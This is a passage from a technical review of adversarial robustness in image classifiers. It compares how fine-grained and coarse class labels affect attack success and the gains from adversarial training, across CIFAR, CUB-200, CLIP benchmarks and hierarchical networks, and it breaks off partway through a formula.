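Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) compared CUB-200 with Animals with Attributes 2, a coarser collection of 50 kinds of animal, in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*. Both collections list attributes for each class, such as "blue head" or "has claws". The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-152, a large network, on each collection and attacked it with a multi-step version of FGSM. Their smallest perturbation budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255.

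At this budget, accuracy fell 50 points on the birds, from 81% to 31%, and 23 points on the animals, from 93.5% to 70.5%. The network kept 38% of its clean accuracy on the birds and 75% on the animals.

Gulshad and colleagues also built a second classifier, which used the network's features to predict a picture's attributes and then chose the class whose attribute list matched best. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the same attacked pictures in both collections. To find out why, they took the pictures that the attack had made the ordinary network misclassify and compared how far the predicted attributes had moved with the distance between the attribute lists of the correct and wrong classes. The predicted attributes moved by less than this distance for the animals and by about as much for the birds. The researchers concluded that a small change in attributes is enough to cause a mistake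 between coarse classes, while fine classes need a large one.

The two studies measured different changes, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that similar birds are easier to attack. Cui and colleagues measured the change to the pixels, which a perturbation budget limits. The other study measured the change in the predicted attributes, which are an output of the network and can change a lot after a small change to the pixels. The equal 20-point drops are weak evidence that attributes protect fine classes, because the attack targeted only the ordinary classifier. An attack designed to fool the attribute classifier might do much more damage.

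The 50-point and 23-point drops are themselves hard to compare. The bird network had to choose among four times as many classes, with about 27 training images per class compared with 444 for each kind of animal. The attack may also have been weak. A standard network that keeps 75% of its clean accuracy at 2.6/255 would be unusually robust, given that the CLIP model tested by Dong and colleagues kept only 12% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 before adversarial training. A stronger attack might have brought accuracy on both collections close to zero, largely removing the difference between them at this perturbation size.

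### Newer models and larger pictures

These experiments all date from 2019 or 2020 and used older kinds of network. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately varied class granularity on CLIP or on vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

The closest study to a replication is *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, which used DeepFool on ImageNet pictures. One network sorted the pictures into eight broad groups, such as birds and vehicles, and a separate network for each group then picked the fine class. Altering the broad group took an average change of 0.45% of the picture's l2 size, and altering the fine class took 0.20%. The ratio of about 2.3 is the same as for the easy and hard birds, but the match may be a coincidence. The paper's aim was to test a new attack, and its fine networks averaged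 about 49 classes each, compared with eight for the coarse one, and had lower clean accuracy (78–90% compared with 96%). Although the experiment is recent, its networks were of the VGG-16 type, a design from 2014.

Image resolution may also affect the results. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments on image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On one dataset, as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause any mistake fell by a factor of about 15. Resolution could therefore matter more than granularity when comparing datasets, but not when comparing the bird sets, which all came from the same collection.

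The same experiments suggest that similarity between classes could matter less at higher image resolutions. At the lowest resolution, the squared size of the change needed to force a mistake into one particular class was 3.8 times that needed to cause any mistake. The ratio fell to about 2.3 at the highest resolution. If distant classes become almost as easy to reach as similar ones, using coarse classes gives less protection against attack. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying resolution and granularity together.

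Recent papers on CLIP include both coarse and fine datasets. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) sorted 16 datasets into general, fine-grained, scene and domain-specific groups, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used similar groups. Both papers tested defences, and their groups are only a rough guide to granularity. For example, Xing and colleagues put a dataset of aircraft models in the domain-specific group, although Cui and colleagues had scored it the finest of seven datasets.

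A bigger obstacle is that undefended CLIP has almost no robustness to compare. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), CLIP's highest accuracy under PGD on any of 16 datasets was 0.94%, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.00% on pets, flowers, food, cars and aircraft, which is consistent with fine classes being easier to attack, but also on ImageNet and on PCAM, a collection of tissue images with only two classes. Differences of less than one percentage point are too small to show whether granularity matters. Measuring the smallest change to an image that makes an attack succeed, as Cui and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

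When the standard network has zero accuracy under attack on both fine and coarse classes, any difference in the absolute gain comes from how well adversarial training works on each set. This is true no matter how much easier the fine classes were to attack beforehand.

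## Which image datasets gain most from adversarial training?

Adversarial training adds the most percentage points of robust accuracy on datasets with a few very different classes. With the same network and training method, robust accuracy rises by 67 points on CIFAR-10 but only 39 on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 accounts for about half of this difference. Datasets of birds, cars and aircraft seem to gain even less, though the evidence for them is weaker. But a dataset of pet breeds, which is also fine-grained, gains as much as the coarse datasets.

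### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images per class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published defences on both datasets by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 73.7% on CIFAR-10 (set in 2024) and 42.7% on CIFAR-100 (set in 2023). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two leaders, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard.

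Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, claimed higher scores of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100. They took the best adversarially trained networks and replaced any internal value close to its average with that average, to filter out the small changes that an attack relies on. RobustBench now lists their networks at 73.1% and 42.3%, slightly below the scores of the networks they started from. Replacing a range of values with a constant makes the gradient zero across that range, so the attacks in the original test may have missed changes that fool the networks.

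Different networks hold the records on the two datasets, so for a fairer comparison the table below uses two networks that were each trained on both. WideResNet-28-10 is a convolutional network that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023, adding synthetic pictures from an image generator to the training set. XCiT-L12 is a vision transformer that Debenedetti and colleagues trained in 2022, on ImageNet as well as on both CIFAR datasets. All the accuracies come from RobustBench. Standard networks score 0.00% there on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Ma and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100. The absolute gain therefore equals the robust accuracy, and the relative gain is infinite for every row.

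| Network | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Absolute gain | Gain above chance | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.4% | 67.3 points | 57.3 points | 73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 72.6% | 38.8 points | 37.8 points | 53% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.7% | 57.6 points | 47.6 points | 63% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 70.8% | 35.1 points | 34.1 points | 50% |
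| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.8% | 47.6 points | 47.5 points | 65% |

CIFAR-10 gains more than CIFAR-100 on every measure that gives a usable number. If WideResNet-28-10 had kept 73% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, as it did on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy would have been about 53% instead of 39%. Of the 28.5-point difference in absolute gain, about 14.5 points come from lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 14 from the model losing a larger share of that accuracy under attack. Alternatively, subtracting chance accuracy for each dataset reduces the difference by nine points.

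In the CLIP comparison at 1/255, by contrast, the share of clean accuracy retained under attack rose almost equally on the two datasets. But the perturbation budget here is eight times as large, and these networks were trained on the CIFAR datasets themselves.

The difference between the two datasets doesn't depend much on the method. RobustBench lists more than twenty other cases in which researchers used one method and architecture on both datasets, and the difference in robust accuracy is always between about 22 and 30 points. Recent papers that use smaller networks report similar differences:

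- In *Robust Alignment* (2026), an 18-layer network trained with an established method called AWP has a robust accuracy of 50.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.2% on CIFAR-100.
- In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a wider network with a 2025 defence called EMFF has 49.1% and 26.2%.
- In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD has 47.0% and 23.8%.

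CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class, which might explain the difference, but adding images has not removed it. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, with and without additional images. According to RobustBench, the additional images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 36.9% on CIFAR-100, so the difference between the datasets grew slightly, from 27 to 29 points. This is only indirect evidence, since CIFAR-100 probably still had far fewer images per class. A direct test would cut CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class and train the same network on it.

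Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench models with that of standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Some of the CIFAR-100 loss comes from imperfect matches. With exact matches only, the loss is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, based on just ten models, and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The extra loss of clean accuracy also lowers robust accuracy.

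### ImageNet

ImageNet gains more from adversarial training than CIFAR-100, despite having a thousand classes. XCiT-L12 gains 47.6 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and 35.1 on CIFAR-100. With chance accuracy subtracted, its gains on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are the same. The best ImageNet network on RobustBench has 59.7% robust accuracy and 78.6% clean accuracy.

The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, which probably explains part of the result. But ImageNet images are larger, so 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image still allows 3.5 times the l2 distance that 8/255 allows on a CIFAR image. ImageNet also has more than twice as many training images per class as CIFAR-100.

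There are too many differences to tell from this comparison whether ImageNet would still gain more at an equivalent budget. ImageNet's result does show that having many classes doesn't by itself prevent a large gain. However, that gain is an average over all thousand classes, and it could be much smaller for similar classes, such as the dog breeds.

### Birds and cars

*Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) tested adversarial training on the 200 bird species of CUB-200. Nakka and Salzmann cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 × 224. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks using single-step FGSM with a random start and a perturbation size of 8/255. They evaluated the networks with several attacks, the strongest of which was ten-step PGD at 2/255 and 8/255.

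Two existing designs served as baselines. Attentional pooling gives more weight to the parts of a picture that matter for each class. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with "prototypes", which are learned examples of each class's features, such as a particular beak.

Nakka and Salzmann's own method combines attention with prototypes. During training, it pulls the features of important regions towards the nearest prototype of the correct class and pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker should then need a larger change to make the network misclassify a picture. The network has an attention branch and a prototype branch, and either can classify a picture.

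The table gives results for VGG-16, one of the three underlying networks. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images, then under PGD attacks of size 2/255 and 8/255.

| Design | CUB-200, adversarial training | Stanford Cars, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional pooling | 54.9%, 41.2%, 16.9% | 91.2%, 28.8%, 6.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 60.1%, 35.9%, 10.3% | 84.5%, 2.2%, 0.0% |
| Feature separation, attention branch | 63.1%, 50.8%, 28.0% | 88.5%, 46.5%, 21.7% |
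| Feature separation, prototype branch | 63.0%, 48.1%, 28.6% | 83.8%, 47.8%, 32.9% |

A robustness gain can't be larger than the robust accuracy after adversarial training. On the birds at 8/255, the gain was therefore at most 16.9 points for attentional pooling and 10.3 for ProtoPNet, or 19.4 and 18.4 with ResNet-34 as the underlying network. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the same single-step method has 43.2% robust accuracy on RobustBench under AutoAttack, a much stronger test. Under attack, it kept 52% of its clean accuracy, while the bird networks with attentional pooling kept 31% to 35%. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve robustness less on the birds, even after allowing for clean accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.5% for 200 species, so it hardly affects the gain.

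Similarity between species is one possible reason. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked four pictures of the black-footed albatross, a standard network with attentional pooling classified all four as a closely related albatross. The network relied mainly on the beak to recognise both species, and their beaks look alike.

But the shortage of training images and their larger size could also explain the small gain. Single-step training may have limited it too, since VGG-19 with attentional pooling didn't converge and scored 0% even on clean images. PGD training might have produced a larger gain.

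Feature separation did surprisingly well without adversarial training. On the bird images, the standard-trained attention branch had 80.4% clean accuracy and 21.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, both higher than for adversarially trained attentional pooling. Adding adversarial training raised its robust accuracy by only six points and lowered its clean accuracy by 17. Nakka and Salzmann concluded that their method could match or outperform adversarial training.

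This conclusion is doubtful because ten-step PGD with a single loss would not count as a strong attack today. Nakka and Salzmann's own results on Stanford Cars suggest that it missed many harmful changes. The prototype branch kept 32.9% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly at 8/255, but only 23.4% on images altered to fool a separate VGG-16 network. An attacker who can inspect a network should do at least as well as one who can't, so the branch's true robust accuracy must be below 32.9%. The attention branch shows the same problem on a smaller scale, with 21.7% accuracy under direct attack and 19.9% on the images made to fool VGG-16.

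The adversarially trained attentional pooling network trained on the birds doesn't show this problem. Its accuracy was about 54% on the reused pictures, far higher than the 16.9% under direct attack. Its score is therefore probably closer to its true robustness.

### One network on many datasets

CLIP avoids the shortage of training images because researchers can adversarially train it once and then test it on many datasets without further training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports results for two versions of CLIP trained on ImageNet, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses the ImageNet labels, while FARE, which comes from *Robust CLIP* (2024), trains the network without them to produce nearly the same internal features for an altered image as the original CLIP produces for the unaltered one.

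*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) groups the first three datasets in the table as coarse and the other four as fine-grained. The gains and shares are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean and robust accuracy | Gain with TeCoA | Gain with FARE | Share of clean accuracy kept, TeCoA and FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
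| CIFAR-10 | 88.2%, 7.6% | 25.4 points | 29.5 points | 46%, 48% |
| STL-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1%, 33.5% | 36.9 points | 39.4 points | 76%, 77% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 84.0%, 30.7% | 37.0 points | 32.4 points | 82%, 76% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 84.7%, 12.0% | 37.9 points | 40.8 points | 65%, 62% |
| Flowers-102 (kinds of flower) | 56.2%, 0.9% | 26.9 points | 26.8 points | 57%, 48% |
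| Stanford Cars | 42.8%, 0.2% | 11.1 points | 13.8 points | 33%, 30% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 15.8%, 0.1% | 5.2 points | 3.8 points | 34%, 24% |

Cars and aircraft gain least. Low clean accuracy explains much of this but not all. It matters most for aircraft, where the original CLIP correctly classifies fewer than one in six clean images. The adversarially trained networks also keep a smaller share of their clean accuracy on these two datasets than on any other.

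Pets gain the most of the seven datasets with either method, and flowers gain about as much as CIFAR-10, so datasets with fine classes don't always gain less. Subtracting chance accuracy lowers the TeCoA gain on CIFAR-10 to 23 points and has little effect on the other datasets.

The result for pets may depend on the images used for adversarial training. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so CLIP was trained on pictures much like those in the test. FARE gains as much as TeCoA without using labels, so training on similar pictures may matter more than training on breed names. Nobody appears to have tested this by removing the dogs from ImageNet before training.

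The difference between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 is another reason for caution. They share nine of their ten classes, so granularity can't explain why STL-10 gains 10 to 12 points more, or why the networks keep about 77% of their clean accuracy on it but less than half on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred once enlarged for CLIP, while STL-10 pictures are 96 pixels wide. A property of the pictures can therefore affect the gain as much as class granularity does.

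The relative gain gives nearly the opposite ranking. With TeCoA it is 1.1 on STL-10 and 86 on aircraft, but the aircraft figure is high only because the original CLIP's robust accuracy there was 0.06%. The original CLIP's robust accuracy of 33.5% on STL-10 suggests that the attack was fairly mild. In *Robust CLIP*, two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack broke the original network completely at both 2/255 and 4/255.

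*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports a harder test, with ten-step PGD at 4/255. Adversarial training with TeCoA at 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, raised robust accuracy by 20.8 points on Caltech-101 and by an average of 10.1 points across 16 datasets. TeCoA's clean accuracy was also higher on Caltech-101, at 64% compared with an average of 36%. Under attack, it kept about a third of its clean accuracy on Caltech-101, compared with 29% across the 16 datasets (average robust accuracy divided by average clean accuracy). Most of Caltech-101's advantage at this budget therefore comes from being easier to classify.

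The same test shows how chance can produce an apparent gain. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite pictures in ten classes, TeCoA trained at 1/255 raised robust accuracy from zero to 9.8%. A model that gave the same answer for every picture would score about 10%, so there was no gain above chance. Clean accuracy fell from 42.6% to 16.4%.

### Attacking only some classes during training

CLIP became more robust on car and flower datasets that its adversarial training didn't use. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, studied how robustness spreads from one class to another. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each with attacked pictures of one class and ordinary pictures of the other nine. They limited perturbations to an l2 norm of 0.5 in both training and testing, and tested with AutoAttack.

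Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero for every class. Attacking only cats during training raised it to 37.8% on the other nine classes. Attacking only cars raised it to 17.1%, the smallest improvement from any of the ten classes. Full adversarial training gave an average of about 69% across all ten.

Training with attacks on animal classes generally made other classes more robust than training with attacks on vehicle classes did, even when the other class was a vehicle. Robust accuracy on trucks was 53% after training with attacks on cats but 35% after training with attacks on cars. Losch and colleagues linked this to class difficulty, which they measured by the uncertainty of a standard network's predictions for each class. Cats and dogs were the hardest classes, and cars and trucks were among the easiest.

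Hard classes gained the least from attacks on other classes. Whichever other class Losch and colleagues attacked, robust accuracy was between 3% and 12% on cats and between 35% and 62% on cars. Similarity between classes didn't help much either. Attacking cats raised robust accuracy to 61% on cars but only to 25% on dogs, the class that cats most resemble. This fits the idea that classes with close lookalikes gain less, but cats, dogs and birds also had the lowest robust accuracy of the ten classes after full adversarial training, with dogs and birds tied.

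Accuracy on the attacked class was always higher than under full adversarial training (80% instead of 53% for birds, for example). The network may have learned to favour the attacked class when a picture looked altered, so it probably didn't get better at telling birds from other animals.

On larger datasets, the choice of classes mattered less. Attacking half the training data recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. But this subset leaves out classes that closely resemble each other, such as dog breeds, so it can't show whether half is enough for fine-grained classes.

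Losch and colleagues also tested whether robustness carried over when they adapted a network to a new dataset, using Flowers-102, SVHN and Caltech-256, a larger collection of everyday objects. Attacking 30% of the original training data could give as much robustness on the new task as attacking all of it, provided that the attacked examples counted for more in the loss. Adversarial training on other images can therefore make a network more robust on a fine-grained task.

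## What happens when the same images carry both fine and coarse labels?

When the same network's predictions are scored with both fine and coarse labels, adversarial training raises robust accuracy by more percentage points at the coarse level. The size of the difference depends on how much the coarse classes differ from each other. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the coarse gain is 24 points larger than the fine gain on CIFAR-10, where the coarse classes are animals and vehicles, but 3 points larger on CIFAR-100, where many of the 20 coarse classes resemble each other. Subtracting chance accuracy reverses the result on CIFAR-10 and leaves almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used convolutional networks.

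### Where attacks land

Untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks also tend to produce labels similar to the correct one. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet, and recorded which wrong class each attacked picture received. The confusions were roughly symmetrical on all six datasets, so if attacks often turned one class into another, they also often turned the second into the first. These pairs, such as the digits 6 and 8 in SVHN, looked alike or shared a coarse class. Attacks almost never turned a dog into a truck in STL-10.

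Tian and colleagues altered the 1,000 cat pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set to attack a network trained with TRADES. They used a version of PGD that sharpens the network's outputs before computing the gradient. The network classified 262 of the altered pictures as cats, 254 as dogs, 387 as other animals and 97 as vehicles. Of the wrong labels, 87% were animals, compared with 56% if they had been random. But 86% of the network's wrong labels for the unaltered cat pictures were also animals, so the attack mostly produced more of the mistakes that the network was already making.

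Classes with many lookalikes therefore gain less from adversarial training at the fine level. Standard networks had zero robust accuracy, and a network that Tian and colleagues trained with PGD gained an average of 66 points on the four vehicle classes and 43 points on the six animal classes. The gain was 72 points for cars and 25 points for cats.

Tian and colleagues tested how much a single sibling matters by removing one class at a time from the training data and retraining the network. When the training data included dogs, the attack made the network classify 200 cat pictures as dogs. When it didn't, the attack failed on 119 of those pictures, and the network mistook the other 81 for some other class. They also reduced the weight that TRADES puts on robustness for dogs from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26% to 34%, while robust accuracy on dogs fell from 43% to 34%, so some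 of the gain on one sibling can come from a loss on another.

Some of this confusion comes from the image backgrounds rather than the animals themselves. When Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the cat pictures with plain white, robust accuracy rose from 26% to 40%, while clean accuracy rose by only three points. When they gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, attacks tended to make the model confuse digits that shared a background. Animals and vehicles usually appear in different surroundings, so backgrounds may account for some of the protection that coarse classes seem to provide.

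Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. For every pair of classes, they measured how often 20-step PGD at 8/255 made a network classify images of one class as the other. With the adversarially trained network, the attack easily changed the label from one animal to another, but its success rate was almost zero for some changes from a vehicle to an animal. The pattern was weaker in the standard network. The paper shows these rates only as shaded grids, without exact figures.

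They also looked for the coarse classes inside the networks. They removed the non-linear parts of each network, which left one set of pixel weights per class, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the weights for each pair of classes. After adversarial training, the cosine was close to +1 for two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. In this simplified network, changing an image to raise the score for "truck" therefore tends to raise the score for "car" too and lower the scores for animals. An attacker faces the full network rather than the simplified one, but the full network's internal features formed similar groups.

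Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that these groups are useful for classification. They trained networks on some of the fine classes in four CIFAR-100 coarse classes, then tested them on unaltered pictures from other fine classes in the same four groups, which the networks had never seen. The standard network's coarse accuracy was 90.9% on the familiar classes and 80.8% on the unseen classes. A network adversarially trained at 2/255 scored 87.9% and 82.5%, so its accuracy fell by about half as much.

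However, standard networks also often make sibling mistakes when any wrong label counts as a successful attack. Ma and colleagues measured the share of wrong fine labels under untargeted PGD that still belonged to the correct coarse class. On CIFAR-10, it was 80% for a standard network, 76% after adversarial training with PGD and 77% after TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it was 37%, 39% and 38%. By this measure, adversarial training mainly reduces the number of mistakes and barely changes the share that stay within the correct coarse class.

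The standard and adversarially trained networks differ much more under the coarse-level attack than under the fine-level one. On CIFAR-10, the coarse-level attack always succeeds against the standard network. By the identity that links the two gains, the coarse gain therefore exceeds the fine gain by the share of images on which an attacker can change the adversarially trained network's answer only to another fine class within the correct coarse class.

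### The two gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ma and colleagues tested standard and adversarially trained networks at both the fine and coarse levels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of CIFAR-100. The subset has five coarse classes (fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects), each with five fine classes.

The table shows the gains at 8/255, calculated from their results. Each cell lists the fine gain under untargeted 20-step PGD, then the coarse gain under the coarse-level attack.

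| Classes and training method | Absolute gain | Gain above chance | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.7, 72.0 points | 37.7, 12.0 points | 57%, 74% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.9, 79.8 points | 38.9, 19.8 points | 61%, 83% |
| 25-class subset, PGD | 24.1, 42.2 points | 20.1, 22.2 points | 39%, 49% |
| 25-class subset, TRADES | 28.4, 48.0 points | 24.4, 28.0 points | 48%, 57% |
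| CIFAR-100, PGD | 21.4, 24.6 points | 20.4, 19.6 points | 36%, 35% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.7, 30.0 points | 25.7, 25.0 points | 47%, 44% |

The absolute gain is larger at the coarse level in every row, as it has to be when standard networks score zero at both levels. The size of the difference is more informative. With PGD training, the coarse gain exceeds the fine gain by 24 points on CIFAR-10, 18 on the 25-class subset and 3 on CIFAR-100.

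An attacker has more ways to push a prediction out of the coarse class in CIFAR-100 than in the subset. The full dataset has 95 fine labels outside "trees", while the subset has only 20. Many of the coarse classes in CIFAR-100 also resemble each other. The dataset splits non-human mammals into five coarse classes and puts buses and streetcars in different ones, so an attacker can often change the coarse class by switching the prediction to a similar-looking object. The subset has both fewer outside labels and more distinct coarse classes, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

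On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the PGD-trained network scored 69.8% at the coarse level and 58.6% at the fine level, a difference of 11 points. Under attack, the difference shrank to 3 points. An attacker who can push an image into a wrong fine class within the same coarse class can usually also push it into a different coarse class.

The exact difference between the fine and coarse gains on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. The coarse-level attack was tested on a sample of 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points. Ma and colleagues also used a weaker attack at the fine level than at the coarse level. A stronger fine attack would lower the fine gain and widen the difference. With an l2 budget of 0.5, where PGD-trained networks kept more of their accuracy, the fine gain was 36.1 points and the coarse gain was 43.5.

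Coarse labels score higher than fine labels on all three measures only in the 25-class subset. On CIFAR-10, a model that always answered "animal" would achieve most of the coarse gain. On CIFAR-100, fine and coarse labels have almost equal gains above chance and keep almost equal shares of clean accuracy. Coarse labels therefore seem to help most when there are enough of them to make guessing ineffective and the classes still look very different from one another.

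Training only against coarse mistakes didn't produce a more robust network. Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network on images altered to resemble a random fine class from a different coarse class. Compared with ordinary PGD training, this raised coarse accuracy under untargeted PGD from 37.8% to 41.3%, but lowered it under the coarse-level attack from 24.6% to 22.1%. It also lowered fine accuracy under untargeted PGD from 21.4% to 17.2%. A random target is often a class that looks nothing like the original, while the coarse-level attack tries every eligible class and finds the easiest one. Training against the most similar class outside the coarse class might have worked better.

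### Separate networks for coarse and fine labels

Another approach is to train one network to choose the coarse class and others to separate the siblings. Ma and colleagues called their version a hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. On CIFAR-100, it consists of one coarse network, trained on all the pictures, and 20 fine networks, each trained only on the pictures from one coarse class. The researchers adversarially trained each network separately. For a picture x, a fine class y and its coarse class z, the system combines their outputs as

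$$P(y\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

For example, if the coarse network gives "trees" a probability of 0.8 and the tree network gives "oak" a probability of 0.5, the probability of "oak" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The system predicts the fine class with the highest product.

The table compares the coarse robust accuracy of the split system with that of a single "flat" network trained on fine labels, both under the 20-step coarse-level attack at 8/255. The flat networks with standard training score zero, so the last column also gives the split system's gain in coarse robust accuracy over standard training.

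| Classes and training method | Flat network | Split system |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| 25-class subset, PGD | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| 25-class subset, TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.6% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The split system did better on CIFAR-10 and the 25-class subset, with the largest improvement on the subset. But on CIFAR-10, fine robust accuracy fell from 47.7% to 43.8% with PGD training. On the subset, it rose slightly. Network size can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the split system had about 15 million weights in total and the flat network had 21 million.

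The evidence doesn't support Ma and colleagues' description of the improvement on CIFAR-100 as significant. Under a 200-step PGD attack, the split system beat the flat network by 0.4 points with PGD training and 0.1 points with TRADES, or four images and one image out of 1,000. The split system also had about four times as many weights and was less accurate on unaltered images. With PGD training, its accuracy on the fine labels of those images was 48.5%, compared with 58.6% for the flat network.

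The attack may also have missed weaknesses in the split system. A version made of standard networks kept 3.3% coarse accuracy when Ma and colleagues attacked the combined output, but none when they attacked the coarse network alone. For the adversarially trained versions, attacking the combined output worked better. Ma and colleagues compared the two attacks only on CIFAR-100, so the larger improvements on the other two sets of classes may be overestimates.

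An earlier design followed a single branch instead of multiplying probabilities. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues trained a "root" network to sort pictures into two groups and a "leaf" network to classify the pictures in each group. They chose the CIFAR-10 groups by looking at which classes an adversarially trained network confused, which separated animals from vehicles. For MNIST, they grouped the digits by their features inside a standard network, with 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and 1, 4, 7 and 9 in the other.

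The argument for this design is that a leaf network has fewer labels to choose from. Let α(x) be the probabilities that a network assigns to the labels for a picture x, c the correct label and L the set of competing labels. The margin is

$$\alpha(x)_c-\max_{l\in L}\alpha(x)_l.$$

If the other probabilities don't change, removing labels from L can't raise the highest competing probability, so the margin stays the same or grows. But the attacker can now target either of two networks, fooling the root so that it sends the picture to the wrong leaf, or fooling the correct leaf so that it outputs a sibling of the correct class. The system is therefore no more robust on a picture than the weaker of the two networks that process it.

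Chandrasekaran and colleagues first attacked the root classifier, then attacked the leaf classifiers on the images that the root still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system had 45.5% fine robust accuracy, 6.69 points more than their own flat network. Most of this improvement could come from a weak baseline, because a published network trained with the same fast version of adversarial training had 44.7%, 0.74 points less than the system.

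The animal leaf was the least accurate of the three networks under attack, at 40.8%, compared with 69.0% for the vehicle leaf and 84.3% for the root. The attack usually succeeded against the animal leaf even though that network could answer only with an animal.

On MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 87.1% for the flat network to 84.7% for the system, a loss of 2.41 points. The researchers suggested that they may have grouped the digits poorly. But an appendix to the paper lists the flat network's robust accuracy as 82.4%, which would turn the loss into a gain of about 2.4 points. The perturbation size was also extreme. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.5 would be enough to turn any image a uniform grey. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence either way.

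Bai and colleagues tried to strengthen the coarse groups within a single network by adding a penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The penalty pulled together the network's outputs for classes in the same coarse class. It raised fine accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.9% to 43.2% at the end of training, but only from 46.6% to 47.2% for the best version of each network saved during training. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.2 points in both comparisons. Bai and colleagues didn't test the network with a coarse-level attack, the test that Ma and colleagues' penalty for coarse mistakes had failed.

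### A taxonomy with seven levels

The 1,010 species in iNaturalist-H belong to 72 genera, 57 families, 34 orders, nine classes, four phyla and three kingdoms. Jeanneret and colleagues used this taxonomy to train networks and to direct attacks.

Their attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. Let s_j be the network's score for species j, and let d(y, j) be the height of the smallest group that contains both j and the correct species y. The height is 1 if the two species share a genus, 2 if they share only a family, and so on up to 7 if they belong to different kingdoms. One attack raises the loss

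$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{j:\,d(y,j)\le h}e^{s_j}},$$

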